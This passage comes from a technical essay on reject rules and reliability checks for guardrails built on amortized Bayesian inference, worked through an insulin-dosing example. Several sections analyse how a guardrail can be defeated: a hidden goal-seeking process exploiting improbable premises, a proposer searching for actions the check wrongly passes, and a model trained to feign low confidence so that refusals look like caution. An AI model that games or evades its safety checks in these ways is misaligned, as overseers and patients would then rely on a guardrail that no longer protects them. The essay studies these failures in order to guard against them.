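The second experiment used four hand-picked summaries of tumour tissue. The model left out tissue death, and when each cell had a 75% chance of being affected by it, the test detected the omission almost every time.

The third experiment tested whether a high score accompanies an inaccurate posterior. Schmitt and colleagues used a model of how quickly people make decisions and contaminated 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses or both. They then compared the network's posterior with one from a carefully checked MCMC run on the same model and data. The median discrepancy was 0.25 without contamination, 0.55 with slow responses, 1.90 with both kinds and 2.66 with fast guesses. The test scores rose in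 the same order, from 0.45 to 1.18, 2.33 and 2.68. This is encouraging, but each score pooled 100 data sets, so the result does not show that the score tracks the error for a single person.

The fourth experiment, on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, shows that a single data set is much harder to judge than several. Schmitt and colleagues removed one part of the model at a time and measured how often the test detected the change, with a 5% false alarm rate. The test detected a missing intervention component 99.8% of the time from one time series, a missing observation component 78.9% of the time, and a missing "carrier" stage 63.1% of the time. With five time series, it detected all three almost always. The real German data passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong, because the real data were a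 single time series, and with only one series the test misses a missing carrier stage more than a third of the time.

In the last experiment, a network learned to infer handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4 and was then tested on the digits 5 to 9. The score rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the typical error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99. But the digit with the highest score, 9, had the smallest error of the new digits. In a variant where the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles of familiar digits had a lower score than the digit 9 (0.17 against 2.47) but a larger error (0.90 against 0.69). These figures support using the test to flag unreliable posteriors, but not to measure how wrong they are, although Schmitt and colleagues call it a reliable proxy for trustworthiness.

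A newer test examines the information that the summaries leave out. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trains a second network that uses the summaries to predict the average features of the observations in a data set. If the actual averages differ from the prediction by more than a threshold set on simulated data, the method adjusts the summaries before inference. The paper's experiments include false negatives, in which contamination was too small to trigger the adjustment.

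### Premises with almost no probability

A query about a dose usually comes with a premise *X*, a description of the circumstances. The harm probability given that premise is a ratio,

$$P(H=1 \mid X) = \frac{P(H=1 \text{ and } X)}{P(X)}.$$

Suppose the premise is the marathon after a two-day fast, which has a probability of one in a million under the model, and the exact probability of harm given this premise is 3%. The numerator is then 3 × 10⁻⁸. An algorithm that underestimates it by 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ returns 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit, so the dose is allowed. If the premise had a probability of 10%, the same error would change the answer by less than 10⁻⁶. Dividing by *P*(*X*) multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/*P*(*X*).

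A network that outputs the conditional probability directly avoids the division, but a million training simulations would contain only about one case like this. Rejection sampling, which discards every run that contradicts the premise, has the same problem, since collecting 2,000 usable draws would take about two billion simulations.

If a question's premise has probability zero under the model, the conditional probability of any answer is 0/0, so any answer is consistent with the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as a safety problem. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that answers questions from a Bayesian world model, has no goals of its own and can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Its training objective normally has a single best answer to each question, but when the premise is contradictory, every answer scores equally well. The paper warns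 that a hidden goal-seeking process could use this freedom to choose answers that influence the world.

The proposed guardrail would therefore reject any query with an impossible premise. It could also reject a query, or refer it to a human, if the premise's probability is below a small threshold, especially when harm could result. Without this threshold, a capable AI system with conflicting goals might find convoluted scenarios in which numerical instability makes a harmful action look safe. The paper proposes no value for the threshold and reports no test of the rule.

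Choosing a threshold is difficult because the probability of a premise depends on how much detail it contains. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in two weeks. If even the most likely value of each reading has a probability of one in five given the earlier ones, any complete record has a probability below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰. A threshold of one in a million would reject every patient's record. The system could apply the threshold only to the hypothetical part of the query, or it could compare the premise with simulated premises of the same length and detail, which is in effect another test for unusual inputs.

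Continuous quantities add a further difficulty because any exact value has probability zero. Programs usually use probability densities instead, but these do not always determine a unique answer. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a query conditions on their being equal. The probability that *A* exceeds 1/2 is 1/2 if "equal" means that the difference *A* − *B* approaches zero, but 3/4 if it means that the ratio *A*/*B* approaches one, because a given tolerance in the ratio allows larger differences at larger values. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) quotes the advice to state explicitly which limit is being taken. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by restricting which zero-probability events a program may condition on.

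In extreme cases no algorithm can compute the conditional probability. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two random variables that a computer can simulate, but whose conditional distribution encodes the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. So no general inference algorithm can exist, however slow. They also proved that the conditional distribution becomes computable if independent noise with a sufficiently smooth, bounded density is added to the measurements. A glucose model with realistic sensor noise may well meet that condition.

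A threshold also depends on an estimate of *P*(*X*), which may come from the same network as the harm probability. The estimate is likely to be poor for rare premises, and if it is too high, the query gets through. If the premise has actually occurred, a low estimate may mean that the model is wrong. An example is a patient who has run a marathon after a two-day fast, which the model considered nearly impossible.

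### Processes outside every hypothesis

When blood sugar falls, hormones normally prompt the liver to release glucose. This response can weaken after many years of diabetes. Suppose the insulin model assumes that the response always works, and a patient who lacks it has had two weeks of readings that never fell low. The readings follow the same distribution as a simulated patient's, so any test of them flags this person as often as a simulated one, 5% of the time at the default level. A large dose could still have a 0.4% chance of causing harm under the model and a 5% chance in reality.

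Schmitt and colleagues define a model as well specified if the data it generates are close enough to the data from the real process. By that definition, the model is well specified for this patient, because the difference would appear only after an action absent from the data. A guardrail also requires the model to be right about actions, including ones nobody has tried yet.

Posterior predictive checks can find some errors that a general test for unusual inputs misses. The system draws parameters from the approximate posterior, simulates a two-week record for each draw, and compares a feature of these records with the same feature of the real one. Suppose the patient had six lows, all after exercise, while the simulated records average 1.5. If the simulated counts follow a Poisson distribution, only about 9 in 2,000 records have six or more. The patient's data may look typical of simulated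 patients in general, since some of them have six lows, but they don't fit the parameters inferred for this patient.

Developers can also base a posterior predictive check on a feature that matters for harm, such as the number of lows or the steepest fall after a dose. But the same readings have already shaped the posterior, so the simulated records tend to resemble them and the check is easy to pass. Schmitt and colleagues call such checks an indirect measure of model error because the results depend on the quality of the approximate posterior. The check would also miss the patient whose liver response has failed, since nothing in the readings depends on that response.

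The system can consider more hypotheses, but that does not guarantee that the right one is among them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for good theories to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system every existing human scientific theory as a candidate, so that it does not overlook a known explanation. If someone could turn the medical literature into a working simulation, this might supply the insulin model with the missing liver response, but it would not help with a mechanism that nobody has described.

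### Limits on detecting foreign inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that training a generative model on ordinary inputs and rejecting any input with a low probability density can fail badly. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows the same pattern in models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, or on faces. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term for inputs unlike the training data.) These models gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. The effect was strongest when the out-of-distribution images were simpler than the training images.

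An input can have high density and still be atypical. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at an ordinary draw. Yet practically every draw lies about 32 units from the centre, so an input at the centre would be extremely unusual.

The Mahalanobis test has a similar weakness because it flags only large distances. The COVID-19 network of Schmitt and colleagues used 192 summaries. If these followed a standard bell curve, nearly all simulated data sets would have distances between 12 and 16. A fault that drove every summary towards its average could give a distance of 5. Simulated data would almost never produce a distance that small, but the test would not flag it. Flagging unusually small distances as well would fix this.

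Researchers have proposed many corrections to density-based detection since 2019, including comparing two models and adjusting for input complexity. According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), these methods still reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers. The paper's method uses more of the model's internal values, but it judges batches of inputs, so it does not suit a system that needs to check a single query.

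The method in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs each input before computing its density, with stronger perturbations for inputs that less closely resemble a stored set of ordinary examples. On standard benchmarks, this gave ordinary inputs higher densities than foreign ones. The method worked even when the model received meaningless noise in place of the input, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored examples. *OOD Detection with immature Models* found that partly trained models detected foreign inputs better than fully trained ones in most cases.

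The problem may be less severe for a few summary statistics than for images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the problem is rare in tabular data, and a short list of glucose summaries is more like a table row than an image.

Detectors that use a network's learned features can fail in a different way, by missing unfamiliar inputs whose features overlap with those of a training class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance of its internal features could pick out dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two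 overlapped.

In larger networks trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, even a linear classifier trained on both ordinary and foreign examples could not fully separate their features on difficult data sets. Restricting the distance to the most useful feature directions raised the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required foreign examples, and the best directions for one foreign data set made detection worse on others. The same problem could affect the summaries of an amortized network, since it learns them to infer parameters. For example, a summary network for insulin sensitivity may discard signs of an illness that its simulator never produces.

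Theoretical results explain why detection needs assumptions about what foreign inputs look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning to detect them is impossible in several settings and identifies practical conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a learner that sees only ordinary examples can fail even if ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap, and even if the number of examples it needs may vary without limit from one problem to another. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between ordinary and foreign inputs.

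Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every ordinary one. The learner can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If the ordinary inputs also fit within a region of known size, the same sample size is enough for every such problem. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when either the ordinary or the foreign inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

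But the required number of examples can be huge. If ten summaries each vary over a range ten times as wide as τ, covering all combinations takes billions of examples. Developers of amortized networks can at least generate more examples with the simulator, which they couldn't do with a fixed data set. The assumption of a gap between ordinary and foreign inputs is harder to meet. With realistic sensor noise, the simulator can produce any sequence of readings with some small probability, so the two kinds of input overlap and no threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed failures.

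## Setting the rule for when to reject

For each diagnostic, such as k-hat or the Mahalanobis distance, developers have to choose the value at which the system rejects. A stricter threshold sends more people to the fallback but lets through fewer wrong posteriors. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970 for a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose the insulin program must either decide whether a sudden drop in the readings is a real low or a sensor fault, or ask for a finger-prick test. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a correct one, and ε for the test. If the likelier explanation has posterior probability *m*, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − *m*, so the program should ask for the test whenever 1 − *m* exceeds ε. With ε = 0.1, it decides itself only if one explanation has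 a probability of at least 90%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that the loss for rejection should be below 0.5 here, since a coin flip is wrong only half the time.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any table of losses. Let ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) be the loss from answering *ŷ* when the truth is *y*. The smallest expected loss that the classifier can achieve on input *x* is

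$$r^*(x) = \min_{\hat y} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, \hat y),$$

and it should reject if *r*\*(*x*) is greater than ε. At equality either choice is equally good.

Unequal losses change the result a great deal. Suppose that mistaking a fault for a low has a loss of 1, because the person eats sugar needlessly, but missing a real low has a loss of 20. If the posterior probability of a fault is 97%, the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for deciding on a fault and 0.97 for deciding on a low. Both are above 0.1, the loss for asking for the test, so the program should ask for it even though it is 97% sure. It can dismiss the drop without a test only if the probability of a real low is at most 0.5%. The loss for rejecting can also vary with the input, since a finger-prick test is more of a burden at three in the morning than at noon. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this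 variation.

### Trading coverage against risk

These costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car that can disengage its autopilot. Instead of setting costs, they fix a target for the selective risk and accept as many cases as that target allows. Developers can also fix the coverage and minimize the risk. Computing risk and coverage at every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, which shows how much rejecting more cases reduces the risk.

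Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations have the same kind of solution. The classifier gives its best answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and rejects the case when it is above, and only the threshold differs between formulations. Developers can build such a rule from any score that ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss, without knowing the exact losses.

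The choice of score matters a lot in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. One was the network's highest class probability, and the other measured how much the output varied when random units were switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the class probability and more than 20% with the other score.

A target for the average risk can permit individual actions that are much riskier than the target. Suppose half of all proposed doses have a 0.2% chance of causing a low, a fifth have a 2% chance, and the rest have a 5% chance. The target is an average of 1% among released doses. Releasing only the two safer groups gives an average of 0.71%, so the rule with the highest coverage also releases one in six of the 5% doses, picked at random, which brings the average to exactly 1%. Franc and colleagues' solution includes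 this kind of randomization at the threshold. A guardrail that must protect each person needs a limit on the risk of every action as well as on the average.

### When the posterior itself is in doubt

Chow's rule takes the posterior probabilities as given, but here they may be unreliable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when the posterior probabilities are exact, which it calls "impossible in practice". Hendrickx and colleagues likewise consider the rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimates. They prefer a threshold based on the classifier's error rates measured on test data, which is equivalent to Chow's rule when the probabilities are exact.

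For the patient whose small second mode the algorithm missed, the reported probability of harm was 0, so Chow's rule would accept the dose.

Recalibrating the probabilities does not solve this. Common methods apply the same increasing function to every estimate, which might turn a reported 0.3% into 0.6%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains that such a function keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot correct errors in their ranking. The patient with the missing mode would still have the lowest estimated risk.

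To change the order, the rule must use information from outside the estimate, such as the diagnostics. Franc and colleagues show that a score can be learned by training a second model to predict a classifier's recorded losses on examples. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) did something similar for forecasts in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*. They observe that a forecaster can give narrow intervals in conditions where it is systematically wrong, so their second model ignores the forecast and uses features of the recent data to predict how large the error will be relative to others in the same series. On the collections used for training, its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual errors of between 0.71 and 0.90. The correlation fell on new collections, but retraining on 30% of the new data reversed much of the drop.

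Developers of the insulin program could run slow, careful inference on several thousand simulated patients and record how far off the fast harm estimate was for each. They could then train a second model to predict this error from k-hat, the Mahalanobis distance and other diagnostics. The slow method must not fail in the same ways as the fast one. If both miss the same mode, the recorded error is zero, and the second model is trained to predict no error in cases where the harm estimate is wrong.

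A simpler option is to set a threshold for each diagnostic and reject if any of them fails. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this "or" rule as a way to combine a check for ambiguous cases with a check for unfamiliar ones. But false alarms add up, so three independent checks that each reject 5% of good posteriors together reject about 14%. A single threshold for everyone is also suitable only if the score is equally reliable for all kinds of patient. Where it is not, Hendrickx and colleagues suggest separate thresholds, which require more data to set.

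### A threshold for actions

A guardrail decides whether to release an action, so the rule needs the consequences of acting and of falling back. Let the action bring a benefit *b* and cause harm with probability *p*, at a loss of *L*. The fallback costs *c* in delay or inconvenience and causes harm with probability *q*, at the same loss. Acting is worth *b* − *pL* on average, and falling back is worth −*c* − *qL*. Acting is better if

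$$b - pL > -c - qL, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < q + \frac{b+c}{L}.$$

This is Chow's rule with the fallback's expected loss as the loss from rejecting. The limit on *p* rises as acting becomes more beneficial or the fallback becomes more burdensome or dangerous, and falls as the harm gets worse.

With *b* = *c* = 1, *L* = 10,000 and a harmless fallback, the limit is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. If *b*, *c* and the fallback stay the same, the fixed 1% limit in the insulin example would correspond to a loss of only 200. A limit of 0.0002 also takes far more computation to check. If none of *S* independent draws from the exact posterior is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harm probability is about 3/*S*, so the system needs about 15,000 draws to bring the bound down to 0.0002. If one draw is harmful, it needs about 24,000.

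The fallback's own risk can largely determine the limit on *p*. Suppose that skipping the dose leads to an equally serious harm with probability 2%. The limit is then 2.02%. A guardrail that refused every dose with a risk above 1% would refuse one with a 1.5% risk, leaving the patient with the 2% risk of skipping it.

If *q* is unknown, the rule gives no limit. Setting *q* to zero gives the strictest limit, but it assumes that the fallback is safe. If *q* could be anything from 0 to 5%, a dose with a 1% risk might be much better than the fallback or much worse. The same world model can't be relied on to estimate *q* when it has failed the check. The rule is useful only if there is separate reason to believe that *q* is small, which is much easier to provide for a simple controller than for an agent with open-ended actions.

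The formula also shows how good the check has to be. Let π be the share of accepted queries whose posteriors are wrong, *h* the average harm probability of those actions, and *p̂* the average for the others. The average harm probability of a released action is then

$$(1-\pi)\,\hat p + \pi h.$$

If *h* is 20%, a π of 0.1% adds 0.0002 to the average, which uses up the whole limit even if every other action is perfectly safe. Developers would have to show that at most one accepted posterior in 1,000 is wrong, and preferably fewer.

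### Guarantees from held-out cases

Developers can test such a claim on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in building the system or choosing its thresholds. For each one they compare the fast posterior with a trusted reference and count the missed failures. Suppose they find *k* of these among *m* accepted cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a classical bound on the true failure rate, the value *β* that solves

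$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} \beta^j (1-\beta)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most *k* failures if the true rate is *β*. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than this solution. When there are no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − *β*)ᵐ = δ. For *β* = 0.1% and 99% confidence,

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603.$$

Developers need about 4,603 accepted cases without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 6,600. If the system accepts 90% of queries, they have to run the check on about 5,100 cases to get 4,603 acceptances, and compute a reference posterior for each accepted case.

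They could avoid needing reference posteriors by counting lows instead of wrong posteriors, since the sensor records lows. But certifying a harm rate of at most 0.02%, the limit derived above, would take about 23,000 released doses with no lows.

The number of accepted cases required, with no failures among them, also grows if developers use the same cases to choose the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sorts the cases by confidence and repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, which takes about log₂ *m* steps for *m* cases. It divides the permitted error probability δ equally among the steps so that the guarantee holds for all of them together. With about 8,000 cases there are 13 steps, and the required number rises from 4,603 to about 7,170.

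They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong about 6.5% of the time on the validation images. Using about 5,000 images to set the threshold, they could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate below 1% while answering 79% of the test images. The measured error was 0.92%. Coverage rose to 85% for a 2% guarantee and to 96% for a 5% guarantee, and the bound held in every case. A poor confidence score does not invalidate the guarantee but mainly lowers coverage. Even the strictest target, 1%, is still ten times the 0.1% error rate that the insulin example requires.

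Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee from the same kind of data. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) considers a family of rules ordered by a setting λ, where a larger λ means more caution. Each case has a loss that lies between 0 and *B* and never increases as λ grows. With *R̂*ₙ(λ) as the average loss on *n* held-out cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

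The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof adds this case to the *n* held-out cases. The term *B*/(*n* + 1) allows for the largest loss it could have, so the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases is at most α. Each of these cases was equally likely to come last, so the same bound holds for the expected loss on the next case.

If a failure counts as a loss of 1, meeting a target of 0.1% takes 999 held-out cases without a failure, compared with 4,603 for the earlier guarantee. This guarantee needs fewer cases because it is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the expectation is over both the held-out data and the next case. Developers who repeated the whole procedure many times would meet the target on average, but they could miss it with any one set of held-out cases. For example, a check with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about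 a 5% chance of producing no failures in 999 cases.

The requirement that the loss never increases with caution also restricts what the method can control. It can control the share of all queries that end in a missed failure, because a stricter threshold can only remove such failures, but selective risk, the failure rate among accepted cases, can rise when a good posterior is rejected. If missed failures are limited to 0.1% of all queries and the system accepts only a tenth of queries, the failure rate among accepted ones can still reach 1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how to relax this requirement. It splits the original proof into two steps, showing that monotone losses make the choice of λ stable when one case is left out, and that this stability is enough to control the risk. A method that is stable for another reason can therefore also have a guarantee.

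*NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to controller design, states that the most cautious setting must meet the target α in every case. For a guardrail, the most cautious setting is to reject everything, which means always using the fallback. If the loss is the probability that the system's final action causes harm, the fallback's harm probability must be at most α in every situation. With a riskier fallback, the method cannot guarantee α, however many held-out cases there are.

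### A proposer that searches for actions that pass

Conformal risk control assumes that the held-out cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound makes the stronger assumption that all cases are drawn independently from one distribution. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes exchangeability as a limiting assumption that may not hold in practice. For example, a guarantee based on adults from one clinic may not hold for teenagers.

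A program that searches for actions that pass the check violates the assumption more seriously. Suppose the check wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, independently each time. If the program proposes *n* harmful actions, at least one of them passes with probability

$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

The chance of finding a gap is 1% after 10 tries, 10% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 4,603. The same calculation gave the number of failure-free cases for the certificate, so a program that can make as many attempts as the developers ran tests will almost certainly find a gap.

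The selective risk depends on what share of proposed actions are harmful, even when the check's miss rate stays the same. Suppose the check passes 90% of harmless actions and 0.1% of harmful ones. If 1% of proposals are harmful, about one accepted action in 89,000 is harmful. If the program submits only harmful actions, every accepted action is harmful.

This can happen even if the program isn't aiming at harm. Larger insulin doses bring high blood sugar down faster but are also more dangerous, so a program that looks for the most effective dose that passes the check will tend to pick doses whose danger the check underestimates. Rewarding the program for passing during training makes this worse, which was Bengio and colleagues' worry about loopholes in the risk estimator.

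Real attempts are not independent. If the posterior is wrong because a hypothesis is missing, submitting the same dose again gives the same answer, so repetition alone doesn't get a rejected dose accepted. But once the program finds a dose that exploits the missing hypothesis, that dose passes every time.

Developers can restore the guarantee by treating the whole search as one case. Each held-out case is then one dinner, including every dose the program tried, and it counts as a failure if the dose released had a wrong posterior. This works only while the program and its limit on attempts stay as they were during testing, so developers need new held-out cases after any further training. Alternatively, they can make each attempt much safer. To keep the chance of a harmful pass below 0.1% over 1,000 tries, the miss rate has to be about one in a million. To certify that rate with 99% confidence,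 developers would have to test about 4.6 million harmful actions without a single one passing.

Manipulation can also produce needless rejections. Rabanser shows that whoever trains a model can make it report low confidence for chosen groups of people while its accuracy stays high. The operator can then deny those people service and present the refusals as caution. His proposed defence checks the model's calibration on reference data and uses cryptographic proofs to verify that the reported confidence comes from the audited model.

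### Abstention in language models

Developers of language models can likewise put the rule outside the model, as a threshold on a confidence score, or train the model to say that it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They point out that a single score, such as the rate of false answers over all questions, is misleading here. A model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, has a much lower rate than one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly, but the second model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest about. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold until both approaches answered the same share of questions, then compared the error rates among those answers.

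At coverage *c*, they split the error rate into

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}},$$

where *r*₀ is the original model's error rate without abstention, *G*_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. That leaves 160 errors among 700 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects a net 35 of the answers given, the rate drops to 18% although the model is no better at knowing when to abstain.

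Much of the apparent advantage of abstention training disappeared when it was compared with a threshold on a better measure of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, which rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When the TruthRL models abstained, the original models had got the question wrong 84% of the time. The figure was 59% for a simple threshold on the probability of the generated text, but 85% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

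Zhang and colleagues then trained models purely for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. The best score to threshold came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is correct. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, thresholding this score gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL at the same coverage, and 8 to 9 points lower than two other training methods. Compared with TruthRL, the error rate was 5 points lower on Qwen3-8B but slightly higher on the other two models.

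A stronger reason to use an external threshold is that developers can move it at any time to suit a different tolerance for error. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. A guardrail needs an adjustable threshold because its limit depends on *b*, *c*, *L* and *q*, which change from one action to the next.

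The probe had to be refitted after accuracy training, which often weakened the model's own signals of confidence. The work is also far from a safety limit, since about 26% of the answers at TruthRL's coverage were still wrong on average, even with the best method. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and agents to future work.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets with questions that have no correct answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

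A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. An external probe might use that information. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show whether a probe could do this, because they scored answers against reference answers, which unanswerable questions don't have.

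## Retrying with slower inference before rejecting

If the fast posterior for a dose looks unreliable and dinner is still ten minutes away, the insulin program can run a slower, more accurate algorithm on the same readings and check that result before deciding whether to reject the query. Li and colleagues designed their amortized Bayesian workflow around this idea, for analysts who need posteriors for thousands of data sets.

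### The stages of the workflow

Before using the network on real data, developers test it on simulated data, using simulation-based calibration (SBC) and comparing its estimates with the true parameters. If the results are poor, they retrain it. Each real data set then goes through up to three stages.

In the first stage, the network produces 2,000 draws, and the system runs the Mahalanobis test for unusual inputs at its default level of 0.05. If the data set passes, the system accepts the draws and stops. Otherwise it computes importance weights for the same draws and accepts the reweighted draws if k-hat is at most 0.7.

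If k-hat is too high, the system switches to MCMC and runs 2,048 chains in parallel on a graphics processor. The chains are in 16 groups of 128, and all the chains in a group start from the same point. After 200 warm-up steps, each chain takes one more step and contributes one draw. The system accepts these draws if nested R-hat, a version of R-hat that compares the groups with one another, is below 1.01. Otherwise, the case goes back to the analyst, who can lengthen the warm-up, try another sampler or revise the model. A guardrail usually has no analyst available, so it would reject the query instead.

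The MCMC chains start from the network's draws, even though those draws have just failed a check. In tests on 20 data sets per problem, this shortened the warm-up for two of the four problems, compared with random starting points. But it could also cause the chains to miss a mode without detecting the error. If 2% of the posterior lies in a separate mode, the chance that all 16 starting points miss it is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, even when the network's draws are perfect. If the chains then can't cross the gap between modes, they will agree with one another and pass the nested R-hat check. Starting some groups elsewhere might reveal the mode, but could require a longer warm-up.

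Like reweighting, this kind of MCMC needs a likelihood that the program can evaluate. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), which applies amortized inference to graph data, notes that none of its three experiments has one. If the insulin simulator can only generate readings, the program can't retry with either method.

### Results on four problems

Li and colleagues tested the workflow on four problems. The first is fitting a distribution of extreme values to 65 observations, and the second is inferring ten parameters of a Bernoulli model from 100 yes-or-no outcomes. The other two use real data. A psychometric model describes how a mouse's accuracy depends on stimulus strength, and a decision model describes the speed and accuracy of people taking an online psychology test.

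| | Extreme values | Bernoulli | Psychometric | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,526 | 15,000 |
| Flagged by the input test | 477 | 481 | 1,313 | 1,502 |
| Accepted after reweighting | 357 | 425 | 1,215 | 827 |
| Accepted after MCMC | 87 | 56 | 69 | 554 |
| Unresolved | 33 | 0 | 29 | 121 |
| Seconds per accepted data set, network (including training) | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
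| Seconds per accepted data set, reweighting | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Seconds per accepted data set, MCMC | 7 | 4 | 22 | 57 |
| Total minutes, workflow | 15 | 5 | 37 | 659 |
| Total minutes, MCMC for every data set (estimated) | 85 | 688 | 2,217 | 11,594 |
| Approximate speed-up | over 5× | 120× | 60× | 15× |

Across the four problems, the input test flagged 3,773 of 34,526 data sets. Reweighting gave an acceptable posterior for three quarters of the flagged data sets, and MCMC did for another fifth, which left 183 unresolved. A system that rejected every flagged data set would have sent about 20 times as many to its fallback.

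The Bernoulli flags were mostly false alarms. All 10,000 data sets came from the same distribution as the training data, so a test at the 0.05 level should flag about 500, and it flagged 481. Li and colleagues found that the network's draws for the flagged data sets looked good, but 56 of the 481 failed the k-hat check. The flagged data sets were no worse than the others on average, so perhaps 1,100 of the 9,519 accepted ones would also have failed that check.

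For the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues deliberately drew the test parameters from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, so the 477 flags reflect a real mismatch. Reweighting and MCMC corrected the computation for most of these cases, but not the prior. The model allows a shape parameter between −0.6 and 0.6, while the test values ranged from −1.2 to 1.2. Based on the stated distributions, about 130 of the 1,000 data sets should have had a true value outside the model's range. Only 33 data sets went unresolved, so the workflow probably accepted around 100 posteriors that gave the true value zero probability.

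This is a risk for a guardrail, because this workflow clears the flag whenever k-hat is good, whether the network was extrapolating or the model is wrong. A guardrail should keep the flag after a successful retry and test whether the model fits the patient, for example with a posterior predictive check.

### Errors that never reach the retry

A retry reduces false alarms by turning some rejections into acceptances, but it can't catch a wrong posterior that already passed the first check. Li and colleagues compared draws for up to 100 data sets of each kind with long reference runs. The draws accepted in the first stage were less accurate than those accepted after reweighting or MCMC, although most were still good by the study's standard.

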